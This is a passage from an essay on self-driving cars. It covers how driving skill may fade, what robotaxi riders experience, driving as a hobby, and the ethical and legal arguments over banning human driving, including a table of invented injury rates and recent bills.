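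A passenger in a driverless car could in principle navigate as well as any driver, by choosing the route and watching for landmarks, but few will bother because the car finds its way without their help. People who never drive again may therefore lose whatever navigation practice GPS hasn't already replaced.

### What drivers notice about themselves

There is less direct evidence about drivers. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about features such as lane keeping, automatic braking and parking cameras. Several thought their skills had declined, mostly in parking. One man said that when a garage lent his wife a car without a camera, she couldn't reverse into a space as she used to.

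Nobody tested these drivers, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own skill. Forgetting how to park without a camera matters little if nearly every car has one, just as few drivers regret that they can't start an engine with a crank. The interviewees' worry about beginners is more serious, because someone who learns with the aids on may never acquire the skill. Both the 1971 experiment and the 747 study suggest that people retain manual control skills only if they learned them well.

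The same paper reviews experiments that did measure behaviour. Miller and Boyle (2019) found that drivers who had used lane keeping still looked away from the road for longer after it was switched off. But Piccinini and colleagues (2014) found that adaptive cruise control made no significant difference to how fast people drove or how closely they followed the car ahead. So only some habits carry over from assisted to manual driving. None of these studies followed people who had stopped driving for years.

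### When an old skill would help

Forgetting how to drive endangers people only if they would otherwise have used the skill. A passenger asleep at 65 miles per hour has no time to take over, and a passenger in a Cybercab has no steering wheel. The skill helps when the car has controls and there is time to use them. For example, a family might reach the edge of the car's operating domain on a snowy evening, or need to leave a town ahead of a wildfire after the network has failed.

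In such cases somebody in the car needs to be able to drive, but not everybody. Keeping people in practice would also cause crashes. By Waymo's human benchmark for city streets, a million people who each drove 1,000 miles a year to stay in practice would have about 3,800 injury crashes a year, around 3,100 more than if cars as safe as Waymo's had driven those miles. The practice would have to prevent a great deal of harm in emergencies to outweigh those extra crashes.

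Simulators could provide some of the practice without the crashes. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer simulators can maintain the mental skills of flying, which fade faster than the manual ones. Downes (2025) points out in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that pilots have to train and requalify when new automation arrives, but drivers don't. A short simulator test every few years for people who want to keep a licence would be cheap by comparison.

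### What passengers get instead

Only 5 percent of American adults said in February 2026 that they had taken a driverless ride, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

Deng and He interviewed 18 people, aged 19 to 29, who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, and took 22 rides themselves. Low fares attracted many of the riders. One paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 in a taxi. Riders also said they felt freer, even though they had given up all control of the vehicle. They could choose the music, open a window and say what they liked without worrying about the driver. One said it felt like "the car I ordered" instead of the driver's car.

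This shows that people can value a trip for the privacy and quiet as well as for the driving. It doesn't refute Crawford, because the riders were comparing a robotaxi with a taxi and weren't driving in either. Riders' privacy is only partial, and those who knew the car was monitoring them adjusted their behaviour.

Riders disagreed about safety. Some were uneasy about having no control, or doubted that the designers knew enough about real roads. Others felt safer than with a human driver, because the car was cautious, obeyed the law and couldn't quarrel with them. That caution annoyed people when it slowed the trip. On one of the researchers' own rides, the car kept prompting them to fasten their seat belts and then set off before they had done so.

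Experience seems to build trust. In a 2024 survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, 76 percent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 20 percent of people who hadn't, according to ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*. But people who distrust the cars are less likely to ride in one, so riding may not explain the whole gap. Among people who hadn't ridden in a robotaxi but lived in a city with them, 34 percent were confident. That suggests familiarity builds some trust, although companies may also have launched in cities where people like new technology.

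All of these were city rides, and most were probably short. Five hours on Interstate 35 would give a passenger much more time to sleep, work or talk, and much more relief from the strain of watching the road, but also more time to get carsick. Drivers seldom get carsick because they know which way the car is about to move. Passengers don't know this, and reading makes the sickness worse because the page stays still while the body feels the car turn. The former driver who planned to answer email all the way to McKinney may end up looking out of the window instead. Working would be hardest on the mountain road, where driving is most fun. Gentler braking and cornering would help but would make the trip slower.

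### Driving as a hobby

Cars replaced horses as everyday transport, but people still take riding lessons, compete, and spend a good deal of money on horses. Driving could survive in the same way, on racetracks, at clubs and perhaps on quiet roads. It already has organised supporters. Alex Roy, a rally driver, founded the Human Driving Association in early 2018, and it had 10,000 members by the time UnHerd wrote about it in 2019.

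Driving as a hobby would preserve the enjoyment and the skill, and might even improve the skill. Nobody would have to drive, and those who chose to could concentrate on doing it well. This would give Crawford nearly everything he wants from driving on the mountain road.

It would preserve much less of what he says about ordinary life. A nurse who likes driving can now enjoy it on the way to work, in a car she needs anyway. If driving became a hobby like horse riding, she would have to find a free Saturday and pay for a track, so the pleasure would go mostly to people with time and money. She would also lose the part of the satisfaction that comes from driving somewhere she wants to go, such as her mother's house, because a track only takes her back to where she started.

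People who drove only on tracks would meet just other enthusiasts, so they would lose the daily practice of making room for strangers. If the driverless cars all stopped at once, a few hobbyists in each town would be only a small reserve of drivers, though better than none.

Horse riding also shows that people may not miss what they never had. Most people alive today can't ride, and very few of them feel they have lost part of themselves. This may comfort anyone who expects driving to go the same way. Crawford could answer that people who never had a skill can't easily judge its worth. UnHerd makes a similar point about what people lost to cars. Streets used to belong to everyone, but most adults today learned as children to fear them.

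## Whether human driving should be forbidden

Driving could become a hobby because people lose interest in doing it every day, or because the law forbids it on public roads. A few philosophers and lawyers would support such a ban once autonomous vehicles are good enough. Their argument starts from the ban on drunk driving, which almost everyone accepts.

### The comparison with drunk driving

Sparrow and Howard argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, and that driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to third parties. On this view, everyone should use driverless cars almost as soon as it becomes ethical to sell them. They call a human driver at that point "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because anyone who takes the wheel adds a danger that other people haven't agreed to.

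The argument needs four premises:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on other people if one can avoid it.
2. Driverless vehicles impose less of this risk than human drivers do.
3. People can get the use of a driverless vehicle at a reasonable cost.
4. The value of driving doesn't outweigh the difference in risk.
5. So it is wrong to drive on public roads.

Showing that human driving is wrong isn't enough to justify a law against it, because many wrong things are legal. Sparrow and Howard point out that the public tolerates considerable danger from cars but resents danger that isn't necessary for getting around, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. They also expect lawsuits to push the law toward a ban. Suppose an owner switches off a car's ADS, takes the wheel and hits a cyclist. The cyclist could claim that taking the wheel was itself negligent. Another victim might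 sue the manufacturer for offering manual control. Even without a ban, insurers would probably charge more to cover people who drive.

### Bhargava and Berkey on vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, make the case more carefully. Their conclusion applies only if driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, are as good at taking people where they want to go, and put others at less risk. The driverless cars they have in mind are also Level 5, which nobody sells, so their argument doesn't yet apply to anyone's driving.

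Bhargava and Berkey's main principle is that if two ways of achieving something work equally well and are about equally burdensome, one must not choose the way that puts others at significantly higher risk. Drunk driving suggests a stricter rule, since people must avoid it even when waiting for a taxi is a nuisance. Someone with a driverless car wouldn't have that nuisance, so Bhargava and Berkey think the case against human driving should be less controversial than the case against drunk driving.

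Bhargava and Berkey also defend a ban on making and selling new manual cars for public roads, by comparing it with mandatory vaccination. An unvaccinated person can infect others and also weakens the protection that a community gets when nearly everyone is immune. A human driver similarly endangers others directly and limits what driverless cars can achieve by coordinating with each other. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of traffic, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. On these figures, each percentage point saves about 110 lives a year up to 10 percent and about 300 between 50 and 90 percent.

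They think the case for mandating driverless cars is, if anything, stronger than the case for compulsory vaccination. A car mandate doesn't require anyone to accept an injection, and vaccines carry small risks of their own, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk its passengers already run.

That last claim is doubtful. A careful driver who would never drive between the cones of a closed lane takes on a new kind of risk in a car that might. The comparison with immunity is also less close than it seems, because Waymo reported its large reduction in injury crashes while most of the vehicles around its cars had human drivers. Much of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on everyone switching. This makes the personal duty to switch easier to defend, because one person's switch would help even if nobody else switched, but it removes some of the special reason for compulsion.

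### Dorf's case for a ban

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argued for an eventual ban on human driving in a column for Verdict (2016). He expected the question to arise in about twenty years, when driverless cars would dominate the roads. His main argument is that a ban would save many lives and prevent many more serious injuries.

Dorf's more interesting argument is about how much risk American law lets people take. The law allows skydiving, and it requires cars to be safe enough, not as safe as the safest car on sale. But what counts as safe enough changes with the technology. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody would now defend selling a car without them on the grounds that drivers can signal by hand. Also, skydivers mainly risk their own lives, while much of the gain from driverless cars would go to people in other vehicles.

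Dorf asks whether self-driving cars would have to be ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers to justify a ban on human driving, but doesn't choose a number. Dorf (2021) returned to the subject in *Why and How to Transition to Self-Driving Cars*, after a newspaper reported that Elon Musk had repeatedly oversold Tesla's driving software. He wrote of the cars' "real and imagined virtues", of which only the real ones can justify a ban.

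### How the comparison changes the verdict

The table gives invented rates at which different drivers seriously injure other people.

| Who is driving | Serious injuries to others per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Drunk driver | 40 |
| Average driver | 10 |
| Careful driver | 4 |
| Early driverless car | 5 |
| Later driverless car | 1 |

If the early driverless car replaced every human driver, injuries to others would fall by half. A government that looked only at the average would have good reason to require the car. But a careful driver who switched to it would become slightly more dangerous to others, so the argument from avoidable risk gives that driver no reason to switch.

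The later car is safer than both human drivers, but how much worse the careful driver is depends on whether we compare ratios or added injuries. The careful driver is four times as dangerous as the car, and the drunk driver is four times as dangerous as the average one, so by ratio careful driving is as bad as drunk driving. Measured by added injuries, it is a tenth as bad, because the careful driver causes three more injuries per 100 million miles than the car, while the drunk driver causes 30 more than the average driver.

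The difference between the two injury rates seems a better measure than their ratio. If engineers cut the car's rate from 1 to 0.1, the careful driver would be 40 times as dangerous as the car instead of four times, but the number of injuries avoided by switching would rise only from 3 to 3.9. The comparison with drunk driving therefore exaggerates how badly a careful driver behaves, even when they should switch.

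The verdict also depends on whether one considers a single driver or a whole country. An average driver who covers 10,000 miles a year and refuses the later car would cause one additional serious injury about every 1,100 years. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if they all refused it, they would cause 270,000 additional serious injuries annually.

### Whether an ordinary driver wrongs anyone

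The philosopher William Ratoff makes the most direct attack on the first premise. In *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2022), he argues that it would be wrong for the state to make driverless cars compulsory on public roads. He does not object to the cars themselves, and says his conclusion is compatible with a moral duty to use them.

Ratoff starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which he takes to mean that the state may forbid an activity only if it violates somebody's rights. He accepts that driving by hand will create an unnecessary risk once safer cars are available and affordable. But joggers who run on the pavement instead of a treadmill also create an unnecessary risk, since they might knock somebody over, yet they violate nobody's rights. He concludes that people have a right only against *significant* unnecessary risks.

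Ratoff argues that manual driving falls below that threshold by comparing a commuter with somebody who drives just for fun. The pleasure driver could have watched television, which endangers nobody, so they add the whole risk of driving. A commuter who drives to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only the difference in risk between the two. In the table, the average pleasure driver adds ten injuries per 100 million miles and the average commuter adds nine. If the commuter violates other people's rights, the pleasure driver must too, and Ratoff finds it obvious that the pleasure driver doesn't.

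Bhargava and Berkey say that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already. This would surprise most people, but they have grown up with pleasure driving, so their surprise isn't very strong evidence that it is harmless.

Turn signals are a harder case for Ratoff's reasoning. He agrees that the law may require them, because he thinks using hand signals instead adds significantly more risk than choosing to drive does, but he gives no figures. In the table, the choice to drive accounts for nine-tenths of the danger that an average driver poses to others, so hand signals would have to nearly double that danger to add as much. If they don't, Ratoff has to accept either that people may drive without turn signals or that the state may forbid smaller risks than he wants it to.

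His argument about drunk driving is stronger, because drunk driving does add far more danger per mile. He even understates his case by putting the American death rate at one for every 1.08 million miles. The totals he cites (32,675 deaths in 3,026 billion miles) come to one for every 93 million, so a 20-mile drive for fun would have less than a one-in-four-million chance of ending in a death.

The case for a ban depends largely on whether a government may add these tiny risks together. If the state can act only when each driver violates someone's rights, 270,000 serious injuries a year could happen without anyone having done wrong, and the law could do nothing to prevent them. That seems hard to accept, and governments already limit exhaust fumes although no single car makes anyone noticeably ill. Ratoff could reply that a state allowed to add up small risks could forbid almost anything,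 including jogging. But jogging injures few people even across a whole country, so adding up its risks would give a government little reason to ban it.

### Whether the machines would pose less risk

Sparrow and Howard, Bhargava and Berkey, and many advocates of driverless cars mention that human error causes at least 90 percent of crashes. This figure shows how many crashes involve a human mistake, but not how many a machine would avoid, because machines also make mistakes. Waymo's record on city streets is much better evidence for the second premise, although it comes from one company and provides little evidence about freeways or snow.

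Careful drivers can object that they are safer than the average driver. Sparrow and Howard note that a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be worse than most drivers. They reply that engineers who can build a car safer than the average driver will soon build one safer than the best. They also say that governments should try to save the most lives, because waiting for the better car would let many people die to protect a few. The first reply is a prediction, and the second justifies selling the cars early but not making careful drivers use a car that drives worse than they do.

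A government could exempt careful drivers from a ban, but it would have to identify them. It couldn't rely on drivers' own assessments, because most people think they drive better than average. It could use crash histories, but serious crashes are so rare that a dangerous driver may go years without one.

North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* reports a British survey in which 61 percent of people said driverless cars must be much safer than the safest human driver, or never cause a serious collision. Only 18 percent were comfortable with cars as safe as the average driver.

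Another objection is that, even if driverless cars are safer, less drastic measures could achieve much of the benefit. *Need for speed?*, a philosophical article, argues that nearly all vehicles should have a device that makes it impossible to exceed the speed limit. An alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, would address another large cause of death. Ratoff cites figures showing that crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,497 Americans in 2016, or 28 percent of all road deaths, which is the largest share that even a perfect interlock could prevent.

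Suppose that speed limiters, interlocks and better automatic braking cut the average driver's rate in the table from ten to six. A ban on driving would then prevent five serious injuries per 100 million miles instead of nine. Over three trillion miles a year, it would still prevent 150,000 serious injuries, many of them caused by people who were sober and within the speed limit but tired or looking at a phone.

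Sparrow and Howard reply that people dislike speed limiters because they restrict a car, but will welcome driverless technology because it frees them from driving. That may explain why people will buy the cars, but not why they would welcome a ban, which restricts drivers much more than a speed limiter does.

The last objection to this premise is that one fault could affect many vehicles at once (a common-cause failure), and a ban would remove the drivers who could keep a city moving. In the invented example, a shared fault would have to injure 270,000 people in a year to cancel the benefit, so the objection is weak unless many of the injuries came at once. A government could reduce the danger by requiring several independent suppliers and letting ambulance crews and some other people keep driving.

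### Who could get a driverless car

The third premise is false for most trips today, including the one from San Antonio to McKinney, and a person can't have a duty to use a driverless car that isn't available.

Price would remain a problem even after driverless cars became available everywhere. Bhargava and Berkey say that an immediate ban on driving would be unacceptable because most people couldn't afford to replace their cars, and many have no bus service. They would let people keep buying and driving used manual cars for a time. They also judge cost separately for each person and trip. An extra five dollars may be a modest cost on a long road trip but not on a trip to the supermarket, and a wealthy person can afford extra costs that a poor person can't.

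This is a good answer for people who can't afford to switch, but wealthy people would have to stop driving first, while poorer people kept driving older cars and paid higher insurance premiums for them. Bhargava and Berkey suggest tax credits for driverless cars, a tax on new manually driven cars, or a government buyback of old cars. A tax credit does little for someone who was never going to buy a new car. Of the three, the buyback would help people on low incomes most, if it paid enough for a replacement.

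### What a ban would take from drivers

Bhargava and Berkey consider the lost pleasure of driving a minor harm. People who have to choose between drinking and driving also give up a pleasure, but nobody thinks that excuses drunk driving. People who love driving could still go to a racetrack.

Crawford would reply that driving matters for more than pleasure, and that a racetrack can't replace everyday driving. But he would have to explain why strangers, especially those walking or cycling, should bear the risk while someone else exercises their skill at driving.

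Anxiety may be a stronger reason than pleasure to allow human driving. Dorf compares people who fear driverless cars with people who fear flying, whom we allow to drive although flying is safer. He thinks a ban would do them real harm, but that the lives saved would outweigh it. Bhargava and Berkey count anything that sets back a person's interests as a burden, so their principle might exempt someone who panicked whenever the car pulled away. Such a medical exemption would cover only a few people and wouldn't justify letting everyone drive.

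### Four kinds of prohibition

People who say that driving should stop may want very different things.

| Kind | What it would mean | Who discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal duty | People who can easily use a driverless car shouldn't drive, but the law doesn't punish them | Bhargava and Berkey defend it; Ratoff leaves it open |
| Ban on new manual cars | Manufacturers stop selling them for public roads; existing cars stay | Bhargava and Berkey defend it; Sparrow and Howard consider it one of two likely laws |
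| Ban on some roads | Only driverless cars may use certain streets, or certain roads in bad weather | UnHerd expects it |
| Total ban | Nobody drives on any public road | Dorf and Sparrow and Howard favour it eventually |

A personal duty could arise well before any law. It would be strongest for people who are dangerous at the wheel, such as someone with failing eyesight who lives inside a robotaxi's service area. The North Dakota article similarly argues that the case for a duty grows when illness or age greatly increases a driver's risk and there is no other reasonable way to travel. Such a person needn't wait until driverless cars are safer than the average driver, because the car only has to be safer than that person's own driving.

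A ban on new manual cars would work slowly. Sparrow and Howard put the average age of an American car at 11.4 years, so many people would still be driving a decade after the ban began. They think governments might instead forbid people to drive any car that can drive itself. That rule would let the owner of an old car drive while stopping the owner of a safer one, and would give people who enjoy driving a reason to keep the old car. Bhargava and Berkey would avoid this by having manufacturers leave out any manual mode meant only for pleasure. But a steering wheel would still be useful wherever the car couldn't drive itself.

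Banning human driving only on some roads seems the most practical form of compulsion. UnHerd suggests the ban might begin in city centres and near schools, above certain speeds, or in dangerous weather. *Self-Driving Cars, Equal Protection, and Federalism* (Dorf, 2016) adds that some new roads might suit driverless cars but be unsafe for human drivers. A government could start such a ban wherever the evidence was best, and reverse it without rebuilding a whole country's supply of manual cars.

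In late 2026 the evidence would support banning human driving on city streets, where Waymo has driven most of its miles, but not on freeways, where California had just forbidden Waymo's cars to drive themselves. The traveller to McKinney might then have to let the car drive through San Antonio, take the wheel on Interstate 35, and give it up again in Dallas. The car would need to stop somewhere safe for each change, and the ban would not cover the long, boring stretch that people would most like to hand over.

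A total ban would bring the largest gains from coordination between vehicles and end some problems of mixed traffic. For example, Sparrow and Howard expect human drivers to learn that they can cut in front of a driverless car because it will always give way. But a total ban is justified only if every premise of the argument for it holds for every road and nearly every person, and it leaves the least room for a mistake.

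### What kind of right a right to drive would be

The Human Driving Association wants bans on human driving ruled out in advance. Its founder, Alex Roy, set out its demands in *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, published in The Drive. The manifesto calls driving "a privilege, not a right", but ends by asking for a constitutional amendment creating a right to drive.

These two statements can be compatible. Driving is a privilege under present law, since a state grants licences and can take them away, and Roy wants to make it a right. He also wants harder tests, regular retesting, and bad drivers to lose their licences. So the right he has in mind must be one that people can lose by driving badly, much as they can lose their liberty by committing a crime. It would stop the state from banning everyone from driving, including people who had done nothing wrong.

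That is a fairly clear legal right, but the association also demands that manufacturers put a steering wheel in every vehicle, which goes well beyond being left alone. Although the association defends choice, this requirement would take a choice away by outlawing the Cybercab and making people who never want to drive pay for controls they won't use.

Some of the manifesto is about freedom of movement, which is different from a right to drive. A blind person has an interest in moving freely but can't use a right to drive. If a driverless car could go anywhere at any time at a fair price, a ban on human driving would leave freedom of movement mostly intact. Until then, being able to drive protects that freedom in practice, since a driverless car company can shrink its service area or suspend a customer. This is a stronger argument for keeping manual cars than the pleasure of driving, but it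 would be weaker if the law guaranteed access to driverless ones.

Roy answers the safety argument with what he calls parallel automation, in which the human drives and the car prevents them from hurting anyone. If this worked, it would remove most of the conflict, because people could enjoy steering without adding much danger. A car that could catch every human mistake would need to understand the road about as well as a self-driving car does, so the two technologies would probably arrive at around the same time.

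Letting cars refuse dangerous turns would also limit the right to drive considerably. According to Planetizen's *Fighting for the Right to Drive in an Autonomous Future*, Roy's association wants every future car to be fully drivable under complete human control, and a car that can refuse a turn does not meet that demand. Roy seems to need such refusals to answer Sparrow and Howard, but if he accepts them, the right to drive becomes a right to steer within limits that software sets.

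### What governments have proposed

No government appears to have proposed a general ban on human driving. The proposals come from academics, commentators and futurists. The journalist Kevin Roose once called for an American ban to start in 2017 and be complete by 2020, according to *No, Politicians Shouldn’t Outlaw Driving to Usher in Self-Driving Cars*, a reply by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. In *The Day You’re Not Allowed to Drive*, The AI Philosopher quotes the futurist Peter Diamandis as predicting that human driving will come to look as reckless as drunk driving and will be banned, and objects to the idea.

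Many of the bills that American politicians have actually introduced would require a human driver:

- In Iowa, a bill advancing in the state House in February 2026 would require a licensed driver in every self-driving commercial vehicle, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle* (2026).
- In Minneapolis, four council members want a licensed "human monitor" in the driver's seat of driverless cars. Waymo calls this "a de facto ban" in CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council considering ordinance that would require "human monitors"*.
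- Minnesota and Alabama have considered similar rules for trucks, though Alabama's bill covers only oversized or overweight loads that need a special permit. Land Line's *Lawmakers scramble as driverless truck debate reignites* reports that Missouri was moving the other way, with a bill to allow fully driverless vehicles.

In New York, state senator Luis Sepulveda wants every vehicle for hire to have a human driver, mainly to protect the jobs of taxi and Uber drivers. *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026), a column in Reason, told him that politicians who delay driverless cars have blood on their hands. The column applies Sparrow and Howard's argument to a legislator instead of a driver, and it depends just as heavily on the evidence. It says that the child a Waymo struck in California wasn't injured, although the NTSB recorded minor injuries. It also argues from road deaths,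 but Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show that they prevent deaths.

The closest thing to a law against manual driving is a draft federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. Under the bill, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, regulators could no longer require manual controls in automated vehicles built only to carry goods. A manufacturer could then sell a truck with no cab, which nobody could drive by hand, but truckers could keep driving the trucks they have.
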